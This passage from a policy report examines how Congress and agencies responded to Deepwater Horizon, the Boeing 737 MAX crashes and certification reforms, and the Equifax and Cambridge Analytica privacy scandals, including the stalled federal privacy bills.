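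The 2012 law on fines, the RESTORE Act, was the main exception to the pattern. It sent 80 percent of the Clean Water Act civil penalties for the Deepwater Horizon spill to the five Gulf states and to restoration projects there. The money would otherwise have gone to the federal trust fund. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, agreed to pay a total of $6.5 billion, and a federal court ordered BP's partner Anadarko to pay about $160 million, so the Gulf's share was roughly $5.3 billion. Congress passed the act as part of a highway bill, with large majorities in both chambers.

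Landrieu, who had opposed Reid's bill, was one of the RESTORE Act's main sponsors. The act cost the industry nothing, because the companies owed the fines anyway. It brought a great deal of money to the states that the spill had damaged, but it did not make another blowout less likely.

### Splitting the regulator and merging it again

The break-up of the Minerals Management Service was the most visible reform. Its director resigned in May 2010, and the Interior Department began dividing the agency's functions that month. A new office took over revenue collection, and in 2011 the department divided the rest between two bureaus. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspected rigs and enforced the rules. The department broke up the agency to separate officials who promote drilling from those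 who police it.

The department did this by order of the secretary, without a new statute. Arguing for the CLEAR Act in the House, Speaker Nancy Pelosi had pointed out that it would put the reform into law. Because the bill failed, the secretary could also undo the split by order, and on 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order combining the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. Had the CLEAR Act passed, he would probably have needed Congress to agree.

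The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives the reasons for merging the two bureaus. They had duplicate managers and computer systems, and their offices were already in the same cities. Revenue collection stays separate, so the conflict between raising money and enforcing safety does not fully return. The department also says the safety rules it adopted after 2010 remain in force. The offshore industry's trade association likewise blamed the two-agency system for inconsistencies and delays.

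The department is less convincing when it argues in the order that reviews traced the disaster primarily to failures by companies, not to how the old agency was organised. The commission did blame the companies first, but it also found that the Minerals Management Service lacked the staff, expertise and political support to oversee deepwater drilling, and that pressure to raise revenue had worked against safety.

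The merged agency's director will be responsible both for leasing on schedule and for inspections that can slow drilling. A 2025 law requires the government to hold 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). Senior Democrats asked for an investigation of the merger shortly before Burgum signed the order (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of the old regulator have also warned that the merger could harm safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

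Staffing levels may matter more than how the bureaus are organised. The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration wants further budget cuts (Saving Seafood, 2026). It is difficult to tell whether the 2011 split made drilling safer, because blowouts on this scale are rare either way.

In August 2026 the new agency proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Later that month its acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, an oilfield services company (Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010.

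## The Boeing 737 MAX and the manufacturer's role in certifying aircraft

The offshore drilling regulator lacked staff and expertise, but it sent its own inspectors to the rigs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to sell and fly in the United States, leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed serious weaknesses in this arrangement. Congress responded with a bipartisan law that tightened the rules for delegated certification but did not end the practice.

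### How delegated certification works

An airliner manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built there. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show through tests and analysis that the design meets the safety standards, and the FAA has to find that it does. For more than 50 years, the FAA has delegated part of that work to qualified people outside the agency.

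Since 2009 large manufacturers have mostly helped certify their own aircraft through a program called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorises the company and a unit inside it acts for the agency. During the MAX project, the members of Boeing's unit, called authorised representatives, were engineers paid by Boeing who judged on the FAA's behalf whether their colleagues' designs complied with regulations. They reported to managers at Boeing, whereas under the older system the FAA appointed such engineers individually and they reported to its staff.

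The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep whatever is new or critical to safety, but it can delegate more as a project goes on. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent.

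Congress had encouraged this delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process, and the agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing manager. The FAA used the committee's advice to expand delegation. In October 2018, less than four weeks before the first crash, another law pushed the agency to delegate more fully.

### How MCAS got through

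The MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. To compete with Airbus, Boeing gave it larger, more efficient engines and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing designed MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

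That consistency was worth a lot of money. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no time in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The House committee's account of what followed draws on Boeing's own emails and records:

1. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.
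2. In June 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, speed trim. An authorised representative agreed.
3. In April 2015 the FAA decided to keep for itself the approval of a safety analysis that covered MCAS.
4. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Boeing did not change this.
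5. On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Later that morning Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew either (a jury later acquitted him of fraud).
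6. In December 2016 the FAA accepted the safety analysis it had kept and delegated its approval to Boeing. A month later it rejected a second analysis that covered MCAS, because it needed corrections, and left Boeing to approve the corrected version.

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

The 2016 redesign made MCAS far more dangerous. The stabiliser could tilt a little under 5 degrees nose-down. The original version moved it 0.6 degrees at a time and would have needed about eight activations to reach that limit, while the new version moved it 2.5 degrees and needed two. The original also activated only in turns or climbs so sharp that airline pilots would hardly ever trigger it. At low speed the new version needed only a high angle of attack, so one faulty sensor could set it off in ordinary flight, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had already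 built a safer MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had watched it do so in test flights. But an international team of regulators found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. Both accounts can be true, because some people at the FAA saw the new version in flight while those responsible for judging its safety had documents describing the old one.

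### The crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. The aircraft had behaved the same way the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had realised that the crew should cut electrical power to the stabiliser. That crew did so but did not record it, and the next crew did not know that MCAS existed.

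On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another bad sensor reading had triggered MCAS four times. By then Boeing had told airlines about the system, and the FAA had ordered them to update the flight manual with instructions for shutting off the stabiliser.

Boeing's design was not the only cause. A Florida repair shop had supplied Lion Air's faulty sensor, and a Lion Air mechanic gave investigators photographs, supposedly of his repair, that showed a different aircraft. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, but both captains had more than 5,000. It is hard to blame two crews on different continents for failing in the same way to counter software that Boeing had left out of their manual.

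After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had. By then the MAX had made well under a million flights, so its rate of fatal crashes was at least five times the worldwide average for airliners.

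The grounding lasted 20 months. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors, shuts off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far. Pilots also have to train in a simulator. The FAA ordered all of this under powers it already had and cleared the MAX to fly on 18 November 2020, before Congress changed the law.

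### What the investigations found

The report by the House committee's Democratic staff described "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. It documented four cases in which authorised representatives apparently did not tell the agency something important they knew about the MAX, though not all of these broke a rule. In two other cases, one involving the 787, FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing.

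The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a milder conclusion. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), put more weight on a shortage of staff and expertise. The FAA's Boeing office had to both certify aircraft and oversee the company's own certifiers, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key parts of the MAX. The office had 47 employees, according to the trade publication World of Aviation, while Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in its certification unit.

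In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the Boeing representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure". FAA staff also reported signs of pressure on these representatives in a 2020 survey, but the 2016 answers are better evidence because the crashes had not yet happened and could not have influenced them.

The investigators also agreed that a manufacturer could follow the rules and still build a dangerous aircraft. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Its February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, added that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Part of the problem was the "changed product rule", which lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft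 by examining mainly what has changed. The FAA had also excused the MAX from having a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. Both crews had to deal with several alarms at once.

### The law of December 2020

The House passed a certification bill by voice vote in November 2020. Congress then attached a version agreed with the Senate to the year-end spending act, which President Trump signed on 27 December. Using a must-pass spending bill was an easy way to get past the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but the certification provisions had little opposition anyway. Republicans disputed some of the House report's conclusions, but they did not defend the way the FAA had handled MCAS. Unlike after Deepwater Horizon, Congress had a ready list of technical recommendations, and no one tied the bill to a larger fight over energy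 or taxes.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act dealt with many of the failures in the MCAS history:

- **Disclosure.** Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to them. Breaking this rule can bring a civil penalty.
- **Limits on delegation.** The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical system until it has itself checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
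- **Independence.** The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it and give them advisers on its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.
- **Staff.** Congress authorised extra money for engineers, inspectors and specialists in how pilots interact with machines.
- **Cockpit alerts.** After two years the FAA could no longer certify an airliner without a modern alerting system.
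- **Outside review.** A panel of experts would examine how manufacturers used their delegated powers.

If the disclosure and delegation rules had been in force in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the redesign of MCAS, and the FAA could not have delegated the safety analysis to Boeing without examining the four-second assumption. The law was a substantial reform, but it relied on the manufacturer to identify critical systems and on the FAA to have staff who could tell if the manufacturer was wrong.

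### The case for delegation and the case against

Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency had about 45,000 employees, most of them in air traffic control, so it would have had to grow by more than a fifth. Hiring would also have been difficult, because the people who know most about a new flight-control computer generally work for the company that designed it.

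Delegation also has a good record. The international team noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. Over the decade before its report, US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident. That record shows that delegation can work, but it also reflects many other safeguards, such as pilot training and air traffic control, and excludes the two MAX crashes abroad.

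Critics object that engineers cannot easily refuse to approve a design when refusing would delay a project on which their managers' bonuses depend. Delegation can also create the shortage of FAA expertise that supposedly justifies it, since FAA engineers who no longer examine difficult systems gradually lose the ability to do so. Pressure from Boeing continued after the crashes. A Republican-led investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

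Few people in Congress wanted the FAA to do all the certification work itself, so the more practical dispute was over who should choose, pay and manage the company's certifiers. The House's 2010 offshore drilling bill had proposed a stronger separation, in which the regulator would choose the inspectors and the oil companies would pay them. The aviation law left the certifiers on Boeing's payroll but gave the FAA more say over who they were. This was probably a reasonable compromise, but it would work only if the FAA was willing to use its new powers against a company it needed.

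The history of MCAS partly supports both sides. Boeing's employees noticed the danger of relying on a single sensor, and a system that required them to report to the FAA might have brought it to light. But the FAA originally kept the relevant safety analysis for itself and still missed the problem. The international team thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special study and found that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The agency produced 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

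### The 2022 extension

The deadline for cockpit alerts was 27 December 2022. The FAA had still not certified two new versions, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, so Boeing would have had to redesign their cockpits. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10, which was a serious threat because Boeing is one of the country's largest exporters.

Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions of the MAX would be safer if the cockpits matched. Some pilots' unions agreed, but others did not. Families of the crash victims opposed extending the deadline, saying that Boeing had had two years to comply.

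Congress exempted both versions in another year-end spending act. In return, Boeing had to add another check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and airlines would have to fit these to older MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. The retrofit requirement improved on the 2020 deadline, which had applied only to new designs. But Congress had set that deadline after 346 deaths and waived it when Boeing missed it, so the next deadline may be less credible.

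### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

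The 2020 law mainly addressed design, while the door plug accident resulted from a manufacturing failure. The accident also suggests that ending delegation would not be enough. In 2019 the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, so its own staff had approved this aircraft a few months before the accident. An inspector looking at a finished cabin could not see that bolts were missing behind the wall panel. Closer supervision on the factory floor might have revealed the missing paperwork, and the safety board concluded in 2025 that weak FAA oversight had contributed to the accident.

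The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection, limited Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month and put more inspectors in Boeing's factories. The agency again acted without waiting for Congress, and the production cap probably hurt Boeing more than any fine the agency could have imposed.

The FAA took two years to appoint the expert panel that Congress ordered in 2020, and the panel reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to make retaliation harder, but managers could still affect the pay and layoff ranking of employees acting for the FAA.

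### Returning some powers to Boeing

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the kind of interference that the 2020 law was meant to stop. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off on a MAX that did not meet standards so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule.

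Two weeks later the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, alternating weeks with the agency. In October 2025 the FAA raised the MAX production cap to 42 aircraft a month.

The FAA said that production quality had improved and that sharing the work would give its inspectors more time to watch aircraft being built. The door-plug case partly supports this argument, because a final check is a poor way to find a missing bolt. The alternating weeks also let the agency compare its findings with Boeing's. The timing was still awkward, and the benefit depends on whether the FAA moves inspectors to the factory floor.

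Other reforms have moved slowly. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed two as open. One was to update the changed product rule, under which Boeing had certified the MAX as a version of a 1967 design. The other was to require the FAA group that evaluates pilot training and manuals to formally document its approvals. An official in that group had agreed by email to let Boeing delete MCAS from the pilots' manual.

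## Equifax, Cambridge Analytica and the missing federal privacy law

Congress tightened aircraft certification less than two years after the second 737 MAX crash. It has never passed a general law on how companies may collect, use and protect personal data, although two scandals, at Equifax in 2017 and Facebook in 2018, affected much of the population and angered both parties. Existing federal law covers particular kinds of information, such as medical records, credit reports and data about children under 13. Bills to cover the rest failed in 2022 and 2024, and the latest has little chance of passing before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

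### Two scandals and their penalties

Equifax is one of three large companies that collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. In May 2017 hackers got into its systems through a flaw in web software. A fix had been available since March, but Equifax had not installed it. The company noticed the intrusion at the end of July and announced it on 7 September. The hackers had taken data on about 147 million Americans. In most cases this included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which can be enough to open a credit account in somebody else's name. Few of these people had chosen to deal with Equifax, and they could not take their business elsewhere, because its main customers are lenders.

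Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump before the 2016 election. In March 2018 newspapers reported that it had obtained Facebook users' data without their knowledge. A researcher had built a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, so it collected data on up to 87 million people. There is little evidence that the data changed many votes.

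In July 2019 Equifax settled with federal and state regulators for at least $575 million, about $4 for each person whose data it lost. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough for 248,000 people. Millions applied, so each was due far less than $125.

The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for this and other privacy violations. The fine was by far the largest any government had imposed over privacy and equalled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook also paid $100 million to settle charges that it had misled investors, and in 2022 it agreed to pay users $725 million.

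Facebook's fine was much larger than Equifax's penalty, although Equifax had lost more dangerous data. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It could fine Facebook because the company had broken a 2012 FTC order that required honest privacy practices. Equifax was under no such order, so its federal penalty of $100 million went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has wider powers to fine. The privacy bill that Congress considered in 2022 would have let the FTC seek fines for first violations.

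### Free credit freezes and California's law

Congress responded to the Equifax breach with one modest measure, which since September 2018 has let anyone freeze their credit file for free. A freeze stops lenders from seeing the file, which makes it hard for a thief to borrow in that person's name. Credit bureaus in many states had charged up to about $10 for each freeze. The provision was part of the same 2018 act that exempted most smaller banks from the Volcker Rule, and it replaced state laws on freezes with a single national rule. It was useful, but it did not require the bureaus to protect the data any better, and it left victims to request a freeze from each of the three bureaus and lift it whenever they want a loan.

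Equifax at first attached an arbitration clause, which waives the right to go to court, to the free credit monitoring it offered victims, but dropped the clause after protests. A new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule would have stopped financial companies from using such clauses to block class actions. On 24 October 2017, less than seven weeks after Equifax announced the breach, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to overturn the rule under the Congressional Review Act, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie.

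California did pass a general privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been collecting signatures to put a privacy measure on the 2018 ballot. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper said that after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, state legislators expected the measure to pass. He said they preferred to enact a law themselves because a legislature can amend its own laws more easily than a voter initiative. Mactaggart withdrew his measure, and the California Consumer Privacy Act became law in June 2018. It gave residents the right to see and delete the data a company holds on them and to stop the company from selling it.

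Technology companies then lobbied to weaken the act. Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020 with a stricter measure, written so that later amendments could strengthen it but not weaken it. About 56 percent voted for it. According to Culpepper, the companies then promoted milder laws in other states, and Amazon drafted the one that Virginia passed. Most states that have since adopted privacy laws used a similar template. This probably reduced the pressure on companies to accept a strict federal law, since it made California's rules less likely to become the national standard.

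### The federal bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 is the closest Congress has come to passing a general privacy law. Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department lawyer now at Brookings, recounts its history in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round* (2026). The senior Democrat and Republican on each chamber's commerce committee began the negotiations, and three of the four agreed on a text. The bill would have limited companies to collecting data they needed to provide a product or service or for other listed purposes, and banned discrimination in the use of personal data. It would have overridden many, but not all, state privacy laws and given individuals a limited right to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022.

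The bill never reached the House floor. California's leaders objected that it would override parts of their state's law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to schedule a vote. Kerry says he spoke with influential California members who would have defied her if the bill had come up. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the one negotiator who had not agreed to the text, chaired the Senate committee that would have handled it next, so the bill might have stalled there even if it had passed the House by a large majority.

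In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee, produced a new version, the American Privacy Rights Act. A subcommittee approved it in May. Some Republicans opposed the section on discrimination, so McMorris Rodgers removed it, and many Democrats and civil rights groups then withdrew their support. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed letting individuals sue. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the full committee's vote, due on 27 June, and the vote did not take place.

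House Republicans wrote the next bill without Democrats. The SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced on 21 April 2026, would let people delete and correct their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies could collect any data relevant to the purposes they disclosed, so a company could in effect set its own limits by writing a broad privacy policy. The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), and it will lapse with this Congress unless both chambers pass it.

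A narrower bill on children's online safety got further. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, agreed to add privacy protections for children and a registry of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data (Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026)). The House passed it by 266 to 117 on 29 June. The sponsors of a rival Senate bill refused to support it because it lacked their requirement that platforms take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, then blocked the Senate bill over that requirement, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety*. He argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability.

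Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Pallone, who helped write the 2022 bill, is in line to chair the House committee (Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). But the party will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed for cloture, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. Kerry suggested before the election that a change of control might push Republicans to settle for what they could get before January. He noted that similar incentives had not produced a privacy law in earlier Congresses.

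### The dispute over state laws

Republicans want a federal privacy law to replace state laws on the same subject, and many Democrats want it to set a minimum that states may exceed. The same dispute is part of the debate on state AI laws.

About 20 states have general privacy laws, so what a company may do with a person's data depends partly on where that person lives. Supporters of a federal law that would override state laws say the current system confuses businesses and leaves people in the other states with little protection. Joyce said industry representatives had pleaded for a federal law because they were "playing whack-a-mole" with state bills (Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026)).

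California's law gives a company 15 days to act when someone opts out of the sale of their data, while the SECURE Data Act would allow up to 90. If the federal rule were a ceiling, overriding stricter state laws, Californians would wait as long as everybody else. If it were a floor, which states could exceed, they would keep their 15 days and people in states with no privacy law would still gain a right they lack now. A floor would leave no consumer worse off, but national companies would still have to follow each state's rules, the burden they wanted Congress to remove. A ceiling set at California's level would keep Californians' protections and give companies a single set of rules, but most Republicans and many companies oppose applying those rules to the rest of the country.

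At a hearing in June 2026, Pallone said the SECURE Data Act would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and Californians from deleting their records from all data brokers in one step (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026)). The bill would override any state rule that "relates to" its provisions. *The SECURE Data Act*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, warns that this could include claims based on court-made law, and so could eliminate many lawsuits over data breaches. Victims of a similar breach might then have fewer remedies than Equifax's victims had in 2017.

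Delay has made it harder to agree on preemption. In 2022 the resistance came mainly from California, but now many more states have laws that their legislators and attorneys general will want to keep. Colorado has one of the stronger laws, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept preemption if the federal protections were at least as strong. The SECURE Data Act does not meet that condition.

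### The dispute over the right to sue

A "private right of action" lets individuals sue a company that breaks a law, instead of leaving enforcement to the government. Supporters say the FTC and state attorneys general can pursue only a small share of violations. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the June hearing that without this right, people would have no meaningful recourse if a company ignored a request to delete their data (IAPP's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*).

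Opponents argue that private suits would mainly benefit lawyers. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, prefers enforcement by the FTC because it says private suits would create "problematic financial incentives for the plaintiffs' bar". California lets people sue over some data breaches, and its law originally set damages of $100 to $750 per person even if they could not prove a loss. If a similar national rule had covered all 147 million people affected by the Equifax breach, the minimum would have been $14.7 billion, more than four times the company's annual revenue. The actual settlement was about 4 percent of that minimum. A company facing damages in the billions would probably install security updates more promptly, but it might also pay a large settlement over a breach that harmed few people.

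Two existing laws support the opponents' worry. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. In one such case, the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of about 9,500 employees, because the courts counted every scan as a separate violation. Illinois changed that rule in 2024. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after a newspaper published a Supreme Court nominee's video rentals. A House committee aide told S&P Global that lawsuits had stretched the act well beyond its purpose. But both examples mostly concern how a law counts violations and sets damages. The 2022 bill tried to limit abuse by requiring people to notify regulators before suing and by not guaranteeing a fixed sum per violation.

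IAPP's *SECURE Data Act* points out that most state privacy laws have no private right of action either. But those states can still add one later, and preemption would take away that power. The bill would also give companies 45 days after notice of a violation before regulators could act. Ruth Whittaker of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, told Roll Call that Republicans had made private suits a "red line".

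Kerry thinks a law can pass only if Republicans get substantial preemption of state laws and Democrats get strong protections with some right to sue. The 2022 bill made roughly that trade, and 53 members of a politically mixed committee accepted it. It is hard to see a better compromise, so the remaining question is whether party leaders will allow one.

### Did legislators understand the technology?

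On 10 April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered questions from 44 senators for about five hours. Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Utah Republican, asked how Facebook could stay in business if users did not pay for it, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about "emailing" within WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service. Clips of these exchanges helped spread the view that Congress cannot regulate technology because its members do not understand it.

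The clips were not representative. Hatch led the Senate Republicans' task force on technology and may well have known the answer to his question. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, produced the quiz app's terms of service, which had put Facebook on notice that the developer might sell the data. In the House the next day, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico got Zuckerberg to confirm that Facebook collected data on people who had never opened an account. Each senator had five minutes, which makes it hard for even a well-informed questioner to follow up on an evasive answer.

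Congress has less in-house expertise than it once had. From 1974 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff of about 140 produced some 750 reports on subjects such as nuclear weapons and computer security. The new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work, and some Republicans thought it biased after it criticised President Reagan's missile-defence plans. The same majority also cut House committee staff by about a third. In a 2017 survey of senior congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit, 81 percent called access to nonpartisan policy expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with their access.

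Congress has regained some of this capacity. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team, which now has more than 100 staff. Fellowship programs place engineers in congressional offices. On AI, the Senate held nine private forums with experts in 2023, and a House task force published a long bipartisan report in December 2024. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the task force, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a machine-learning degree in his seventies. In November 2026 Beyer and two colleagues launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is supposed to work out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and advise Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

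Disagreement among legislators probably did more than ignorance to stop the privacy law. The main disputes were whether federal law should override state law and whether people should be able to sue, which are old questions that arise in many fields and require no knowledge of how Facebook works. In November 2019, twenty months after the Cambridge Analytica story, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate committee each had a detailed privacy bill, and the bills differed mainly on these questions. That year Kerry sorted the open issues by how complicated they were and how much people disagreed about them. He called preemption and private suits "endgame" issues, for which existing laws offered many models and the choice was political. The bills of 2022 and 2024 both failed largely over these issues, as he had expected.

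State legislatures have passed privacy laws even though most have far fewer staff than Congress, so a lack of expertise evidently does not prevent legislation. It may well affect the content of a law, because legislators who cannot draft a technical bill are more likely to accept one from Amazon. It may also have delayed Congress. If the Senate committee had had a finished bill in April 2018, when public anger was at its height, the disputes might have been easier to settle than they were four years later, after several states had passed their own laws.

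Several of the members of Congress working on AI know the subject well. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Expertise seems to help members write bills but to do little to get leaders to schedule a vote.

### Culpepper and Lee on corporate scandals

Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, are more hopeful about scandals in their book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). They argue that a corporate scandal can overcome business lobbying because it gives the public a simple story with a clear villain, usually without a party label. Republicans and Democrats interpret a president's misconduct differently, but most people do not associate Wells Fargo or Google with a party. The effect should be strongest on issues where people have no settled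 opinion, such as data protection, and weak on issues such as abortion, where they already know what their side thinks. As in Kingdon's theory, someone like Mactaggart must also have a proposal ready and keep pushing it.

The best evidence on Cambridge Analytica comes from Culpepper, Lee and Shandler's *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (2026). In March 2023 they surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about technology regulation. Ten days later they invited the same people to a second survey. A random half read an article about the scandal, based on real press coverage, and the others read a neutral article about an ordinary retailer. A total of 3,986 people completed both surveys.

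On a scale from 1 to 5, the scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain, with France and Germany in between. It had a larger effect on how important the issue was to readers personally, which rose by 0.44 points on average and 0.55 in the United States. In the combined sample, readers also said they were more likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take other action. The article's effect did not differ significantly between left and right in any country. Among people who read it, strong support for regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent for centrists and conservatives and from 53 to 63 percent for progressives.

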